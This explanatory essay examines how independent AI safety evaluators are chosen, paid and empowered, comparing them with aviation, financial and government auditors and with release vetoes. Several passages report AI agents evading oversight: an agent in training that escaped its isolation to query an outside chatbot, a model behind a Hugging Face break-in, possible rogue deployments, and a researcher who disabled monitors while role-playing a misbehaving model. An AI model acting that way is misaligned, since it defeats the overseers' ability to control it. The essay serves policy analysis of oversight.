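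Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

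These engineers had the expertise that the FAA lacked, but Boeing controlled their careers. Their divided loyalty contributed to the failure, but so did Boeing's withholding of information from the FAA's own staff. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, so working for the government did not guarantee independent judgement.

Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA now approves the individual representatives, and their contact with the agency is protected. In February 2024, an expert panel reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish representatives through their pay or furlough rankings.

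An AI evaluator is in some ways worse off than Boeing's representatives were. The representatives had detailed federal standards for what to check, and the FAA could ground the aircraft. AI models have few settled standards, so more depends on the evaluator's judgement, and it matters more that this judgement is independent.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the least independent in how it is paid. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic said funding from a pooled fund or the government would be better. Neither source exists yet, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Accenture's specialist AI business,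 Faculty, will lead the evaluations, which include attacking the models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards.

Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models. Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, its consultants would have a harder time selling Claude to clients.

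The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, came out on the same day as the Accenture announcement. Its conditions include that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture does not meet the first of these two conditions. The following month, Anthropic published its own criteria, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

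Accenture could argue that it meets the financial part. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture can also sell other suppliers' AI. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

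But a small share of revenue has failed to protect an auditor before. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. This was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the partners who looked after Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recount how Andersen looked the other way when signs of fraud appeared. (Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, though it separated before the scandal.)

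In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. Other federal rules forbid close business relationships between an auditor and its client. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, these rules apply to the firm that audits its accounts, but not to the firm that checks whether its models are dangerous.

### Evaluators that take no fee

Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, and the company covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use. Gyges argues that an organization that accepts tokens worth millions of dollars is not financially independent, though he does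 not suggest that METR would sell them.

Donations can also come from AI companies' employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the organization's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse, from evaluations of that developer. Donors who work at Anthropic may want tough scrutiny of the company, but if much of their wealth is in its shares, a damaging report could leave them with less to give.

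The link between METR and Anthropic's investors is less direct. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had funded that programme. He suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits he cannot prove it. His evidence of social ties is stronger because METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

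Disclosure only helps if evaluators have to answer the right questions. Transluce and METR use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that includes a checklist of conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that evaluators must disclose whether they currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or soon might. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the correct answer on the checklist was "No". Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. A federal employee in the same position would have had to withdraw from the work.

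He also found that a contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies the report covered. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors to disclose interests from the previous 48 months.

OpenAI requires conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods from its embedded assessors. These requirements go further than the AEF-1 checklist, and would help most if they covered discussions about jobs as well as jobs themselves. They do not settle how to treat ties to a competitor. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in April 2025, and that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. Its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the conflict matters less than it would if Goodfire were giving a public verdict on safety.

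### METR's Frontier Risk Report

An evaluator that refuses payment from a company can still need its goodwill. The best-documented case is METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

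METR made concessions on silent exits, redactions and unflattering claims, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, because it had its working relationships with them in mind. It said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", but stood by its conclusions.

Allowing companies to withdraw silently is the most serious of these concessions. A company that expected a bad result had the most reason to leave, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. Omitting comparisons also removed information that could have pressured the weakest company to improve. METR's choices were both defensible, because the companies might not have taken part otherwise and nobody could make them.

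More money from neutral sources would not have solved this problem, because METR depended on the companies for access to their models, not for fees. A company can use the prospect of future access to influence an evaluator without mentioning it.

### A pooled fund, licensed verifiers or government evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose to break the financial link between AI companies and their assessors by creating an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million based on the paper's spending figures of $19 billion to $100 billion per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

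Such a fund could support a sizeable profession. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, wants $13 million to pay for 14 staff and their work for two years. That is about $460,000 per person per year, so one company's contribution would pay for between 22 and 108 people. AVERI does not conduct audits, and evaluators who do would also need computing power. For comparison, METR (2025) said each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

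The best evidence for a pooled fund comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates. Independent checks found that 59% did. For about half of the 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and their factories then polluted less.

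This is unusually strong evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. But the trial introduced several changes at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A second team could also check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, whereas nobody has an equally reliable way to check a judgment that a model is unlikely to deceive its developers.

Another proposal is for governments to license private verifiers, which would then compete for developers' business. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions:

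- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers.
- Connecticut passed a law that lets the state approve up to five verifiers for a pilot lasting several years. Their certification would help a developer in court without fully protecting it.
- California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a shield from some lawsuits, but it failed.

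Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators and can update their standards faster. But under these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier, as the factories in Gujarat did, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. A verifier's licence helps only if the government is willing to revoke it, which requires officials who can recognise a bad audit. AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged a danger would lose its own money. Insurers would then have a strong reason to be careful, but they would still lack the accident records they need to set a price.

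Government evaluators depend least on AI companies for money. The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. The institute still recruits from the same small field as the companies, and its chief scientist used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also struggles to match the companies' salaries and needs their permission to test a model before release.

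| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Scale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | The company | The company | At least $1 billion from each over five years | The evaluator sells the company's products |
| METR | The company, with METR's agreement | Donors, with free model use from companies | About $5 million sought per main line of work for 2026 | It needs the companies' goodwill |
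| Pooled fund | The fund | Companies jointly | $10 million to $50 million from each company | Companies still control access |
| Licensed verifiers | The company, from an approved list | The company | Up to five verifiers in Connecticut | Verifiers compete to please developers |
| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers | £100 million to start the UK's taskforce | Lower pay, and access by permission |

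### Who should choose the referee

Today, the developer usually chooses its evaluator, and sometimes the questions as well. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delaying publication to fix a security flaw is sensible, but a company that picks the topics can steer evaluators away from its weakest area without editing their report.

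The companies' best reply is that only they can provide useful access soon. No American law gives an outside evaluator a right to enter a frontier developer, and Curi reports a general consensus that the federal government is unlikely to act quickly. Anthropic had METR's team working inside the company about a month after Amodei promised it, while a new government body could easily take longer than that to hire its first engineer.

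That is a good reason for a company to let evaluators in now, but not a reason for it to choose them. A company could let its board safety committee or an outside fund select evaluators from a list of qualified organisations, and keep only a right to object on security grounds. As a further safeguard, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter suggests embedding several organisations and letting them publish their disagreements. A friendly evaluator would then risk embarrassment if another found what it had missed. Some of the letter's signatories work for evaluators that would gain from this, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.

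Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded AVERI, told Kahn he would build a team by combining staff from audit firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities. No member would need every skill, and most wouldn't need to have worked for an AI company.

Such a team could borrow a rule that Bak-Coleman cites from American heart specialists. When their professional associations write treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to a relevant drug company may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain to the team how OpenAI trains its models but leave the conclusion to colleagues who never worked there. The team would get the engineer's knowledge, but its other members would need to know enough to notice a slanted explanation.

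### Whether in-house staff can be independent

Employees of an AI company cannot have independence of person, because they work there and usually own its shares. A board can give them some independence of payment by setting their salaries itself and paying them in cash. They can have independence of judgement if they choose what to examine and report directly to the board.

Under GAO's standards for government audits, internal auditors can count as independent when they report to their organisation's own leaders, but not when they report to outsiders. To qualify, they must, among other conditions, be outside the management of the work they audit. Under internal auditing standards, auditors are also presumed to be biased about any activity they were responsible for in the previous year. An engineer who moved from training models to internal audit would therefore have to wait a year before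 auditing that training.

By this test, an AI company's internal auditors could give its board a trustworthy account of whether its safeguards work. The company's own safety researchers could do so only for models and safeguards they had not helped to build. Neither group could give the public the same assurance, however honest its members were, because the company would still control their promotions and jobs.

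## Auditing after the fact or approving before release

Internal auditing standards presume that auditors are biased about work they recently managed. Approving a model's release would create the same problem. If an auditor signed off on a model's safeguards in March and users defeated them in June, an honest report on the failure would have to include the auditor's own mistake.

Federal law keeps IGs from auditing their own decisions by forbidding agency heads to give them any responsibility for running programmes. An IG can report that a grant programme pays ineligible applicants but cannot decide whom it should pay. GAO's auditing standards call this danger a "self-review threat", and it can also arise from advice. An auditor who designs a control should not later judge whether it works.

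The rule is not universal. Some audit offices have approved decisions before they took effect, and a few, including Chile's, still do.

### Audit before payment

In its early decades, GAO checked individual payment vouchers, some before the money left the Treasury. Stopping an unlawful payment is much easier than recovering it. GAO's rulings on whether a payment was lawful bound the executive branch, and an agency that was unsure could ask for a ruling in advance. Officials who certified an unlawful payment might have to repay it themselves, so they had good reason to ask first.

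These rulings also drew GAO into the programmes it audited. John McCarl, the first comptroller general, angered the Roosevelt administration by ruling against New Deal spending. In 1937 a committee appointed by Roosevelt and chaired by Louis Brownlow argued that an office could not impartially audit payments it had ruled on. It proposed moving the rulings to the Treasury and leaving an auditor general to examine the accounts afterwards. Congress refused, partly because the change would have strengthened the president's control over spending.

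The Second World War made the old system unworkable. By 1945 GAO had more than 14,000 employees and a backlog of about 35 million vouchers. It gradually left agencies to check individual payments and began auditing whether their controls worked. GAO now needs only about 3,500 staff, but the government often has to try to recover money it has already paid out. Agencies estimated that they made $162 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2024, although some of those payments may have been correct but lacked documents.

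Chile's audit office, the Contraloría General, still reviews many government decrees before they take effect. The comptroller has 15 days to decide whether a decree is lawful and can extend the period to 30. The president can override an objection with the signatures of all the ministers, and the comptroller then sends the papers to the lower house of Congress. If the comptroller finds a decree unconstitutional, the president can only appeal to the Constitutional Court.

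This system stops some unlawful decrees before anyone relies on them, and an override leaves a record of who insisted. But it also gives a government a reason to replace the comptroller. In December 1977 the comptroller, Héctor Humeres, objected to General Pinochet's plan for a national vote on his rule. The government retired Humeres and appointed Sergio Fernández, who approved the plan within days. The vote took place on 4 January 1978.

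The Contraloría also audits government bodies afterwards, so it can examine something it approved. The conflict is limited because its approval covers only whether a decree is lawful, and it can still criticise how an agency carried the decree out. An AI auditor could similarly confirm before a release that staff had run the required tests, without vouching for the model's safety. Limiting the approval this way would preserve more of the auditor's impartiality, but the approval would be only a compliance check.

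The Lima Declaration, which the international organisation of audit offices adopted in 1977, accepts auditing both before and after the fact. It says advance checks can prevent damage but create too much work and blur who is responsible.

### The case for a release veto

A government can sometimes recover a bad payment, but a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copied its weights. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta could ask websites to remove them but could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. LLaMA was not especially dangerous, but if it had been, an audit after release would have come too late to contain it.

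A veto can be worthwhile even when disaster is unlikely. Suppose a two-week delay costs a company $200 million and a disaster would do $200 billion of damage. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one in a thousand. But nobody can estimate such small probabilities with much confidence, so the person with the veto would often rely on judgement.

Advisers without a veto can be overruled even when they are right. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials challenged the warning, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. A veto would probably have saved the crew, although engineers with that power might also have stopped some launches that would have gone well.

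A veto over public releases alone would not stop harm from models that are still being trained or tested. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. To prevent a similar incident, somebody would need the power to stop a training run or a test.

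### The case against

A chief executive can publish a critical report and carry on, but has to persuade, overrule or replace someone who holds a veto. The Contraloría came under this kind of pressure in 1977, and commercial incentives could put just as much pressure on someone with a veto at an AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's tighter security after the break-in caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

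Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that in late 2026 the company called for shared limits on all developers, arguing that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. An auditor with a veto would have to resist the same argument before every major release.

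Approval can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody checks properly. In aerospace and the nuclear industry, developers often have to present a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. The Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod aircraft, but a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had written the safety case, a defence ministry team had managed the work, and another company, QinetiQ, had been the independent adviser. An official review in 2009 criticised all of them and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". They had all assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long record.

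Staff may also tell an auditor less if the auditor can veto a release. An engineer might mention a doubtful test result if the worst outcome is a paragraph in a report, but keep quiet if speaking up could delay a year's work by a month. It is hard to say how often this would happen, but the auditor would lose the kind of information that justifies having one inside the company.

### How much changes before a review appears

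These objections would favour auditing after the fact if the audits arrived soon enough. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July 2026. The first, by Jurkovic and colleagues, was published 97 days after that date, on 20 October, and the second after 113 days, on 5 November.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives a rough way to judge those delays. It measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, so it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) over *d* days. The factor is about 1.8 for 97 days and 2.0 for 113 days.

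| Review | Delay | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report of 11 February 2026 | 29 days | 1.2 times |
| A rapid internal audit, as Gomez and colleagues describe it | 6 to 8 weeks | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| METR's review of 20 October 2026 | 97 days | 1.8 times |
| METR's review of 5 November 2026 | 113 days | 2.0 times |
| The Defense Department IG's review of Hegseth's Signal messages | 8 months | 4.7 times |
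| A federal audit lasting a year | 12 months | 10 times |
| The Justice Department IG's review of the Carter Page surveillance | 20 months | Nearly 50 times |

Federal audits often take about a year. That can be acceptable for a benefits programme, which may still work in much the same way when the report comes out. But by the end of a year-long audit of an AI model, the company would have made about three more releases.

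The delays are not all comparable, because the 29 days for METR's sabotage review are counted from the date of Anthropic's report, while METR's two longer delays are counted from the date of the models. Anthropic accounted for at least 17 days of those longer delays because it did not publish its report until August. The report did not cover Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic released that model after 15 July.

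The growth figures also need careful interpretation. METR's trend describes the best public models from all developers, while one company's models improve in jumps. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Companies usually see reviews in draft, so their directors need not wait for publication.

Some findings also stay valid longer than others. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's monitoring and test methods would apply to the next model unless the company changed those methods, but its judgement of the models' capabilities might not.

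Testing before a release avoids the delay. METR did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its June progress report (METR, 2026). But these tests often last days or weeks and mostly examine the model, so they cannot replace a longer review of how the company monitors it. An evaluator that works inside the company all year could do much of that review before a release date is set.

### Who can stop a release or a training run

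Most power to stop a model belongs to the company that built it.

| What someone could stop | Who can stop it | What limits the power |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI release | Company leaders, or the board's Safety and Security Committee | The committee depends on the company for information |
| A major OpenAI training run | Any of several senior managers, under guidelines of September 2026 | All of them work for the chief executive |
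| An OpenAI research job | Safety, security and research staff, or an automatic monitor | Somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency |
| An Anthropic release | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, under the framework of October 2024 | Both are managers |
| A Google DeepMind release | Executives; no independent body is publicly identified | Outsiders cannot tell who could overrule them |
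| The sale of a model in the EU | The European Commission | It may have no power over research before release |

OpenAI has disclosed the most detailed arrangements. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gives the Safety and Security Committee "oversight" of company leaders' decisions on safeguards, but the committee's powers go further. In September 2024 OpenAI said that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed", according to *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds permitted it.

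Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays, but declined to say whether it ever had. Keeping the details confidential may be reasonable, but the public has little reason to believe the veto would survive a serious dispute if nobody has seen it used.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. In the first, research, the company trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet. In the second, employees use it for ordinary work, and it has access to the internet, Slack and the company's code. In the third, the company releases it to customers. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and that the Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at every stage. Reviewing a model before employees use it is better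 than reviewing it only before release, because by release it may have had access to the company's systems for months.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the documents would go to several senior managers such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

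Extra vetoes help less than they might seem to. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss a serious problem 30% of the time. If they judged independently, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But they read the same documents and hear from the same researchers, so they would tend to miss the same problems. Extra vetoes would also stop more safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 10% of safe runs, independently of the others, the three together would stop about 27%.

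For emergencies, OpenAI has built *Control Room*, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Output also stops if the system itself fails. Control Room covers all research jobs that use frontier models, while OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown arrangements, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026).

An incident on 20 September 2026 suggests that human decisions can take much longer than the technical step of stopping a model. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within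 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. It is unclear whether this alert had that priority. Under the September guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, but that would not have helped here because somebody responded promptly.

OpenAI has nevertheless shown that a company can stop expensive work. It paused some training for two weeks in the summer and put its largest planned run on hold, and it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Executives chose to do this after accidents, which is different from accepting an order from somebody else. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, arguing that people would need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in control. He wants governments to stop the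 creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

Other companies also promise to stop in some circumstances. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before suitable safeguards are ready. A company can drop such a promise when it revises its framework, and critics say Anthropic has already done this.

### Designs between an audit and a veto

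A company could shorten the delay by letting its auditor watch continuously, without giving the auditor a veto. OpenAI already monitors its frontier models during research, and estimated in August that this added roughly 20% to the inference computing being monitored. Management runs the monitoring, but an auditor could receive a live copy of the alert log, showing when each alert was raised, when somebody responded and what they decided. With that log, an auditor could have asked about the two-and-a-half-hour wait on 20 September the day it happened.

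The auditor would also have to test the monitors. METR reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If Anthropic had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have given the plan away almost immediately. METR therefore thought that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. An audit of documents alone would not have revealed the weakness or why it was not yet serious.

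Under continuous auditing, an auditor who asks about every alert can gradually become part of the team that handles alerts. The company could reduce this risk by having the auditor question staff about a decision only after they have made it, except in an emergency.

The auditor could have the power to impose a temporary hold in emergencies, modeled on GAO's handling of contract protests. When a losing bidder protests to GAO soon enough after an award, the agency must normally suspend the contract for up to 100 days while GAO considers the case. A senior contracting official at the agency can override the suspension by stating in writing that urgent circumstances or the government's interests require the work to proceed. GAO decides the case by making a recommendation, which agencies nearly always follow.

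GAO keeps much of its impartiality because the protest triggers the suspension, so GAO does not first have to decide that the agency is wrong. An AI company could copy this by starting a hold automatically when, for example, a required test is missing or a serious audit finding is still open. Where the auditor has to use judgement, the hold could last 14 days, about 13% of the usual interval between major releases, and continue beyond that only if the board confirmed it.

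The company would have to decide what happens if the board does nothing. A chief executive could defeat the hold by delaying the board meeting if the hold lapsed automatically, while letting it continue would allow directors to avoid responsibility for stopping the release. Requiring the directors to vote within the 14 days and give written reasons would be better, and the hold could continue until they had voted. Limiting how often the auditor could use the power would discourage repeated holds on weak grounds.

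A company could also give the permanent veto to a body that does no auditing. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, investigators found that the shuttle programme's managers controlled both the schedule and the exceptions to its safety requirements. The investigators recommended a separate technical authority with its own budget and no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would set the requirements and approve any exceptions, while NASA's IG remained a separate auditor.

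Even then, safety officials did not have the last word on a launch. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer opposed the second shuttle launch after the loss of Columbia, because foam might break off the fuel tank as it had on that flight. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision partly because the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight returned safely, which does not prove that Griffin was right, but everyone knew that he had taken the risk over the two officials' objections.

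At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could hold the veto, the Safety Advisory Group could advise, and an internal auditor could report on both. The auditor would examine refusals as well as approvals, since blocking safe models could also do harm. This arrangement would keep the auditor out of release decisions, but the committee would depend on others to tell it that a decision was needed.

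If a body can veto releases, somebody also has to check that staff do not bypass it. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting a review from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft initially denied this to The New York Times, then confirmed it. The board could not have blocked a test it did not know about, but an auditor with access to Microsoft's deployment records could have found it.
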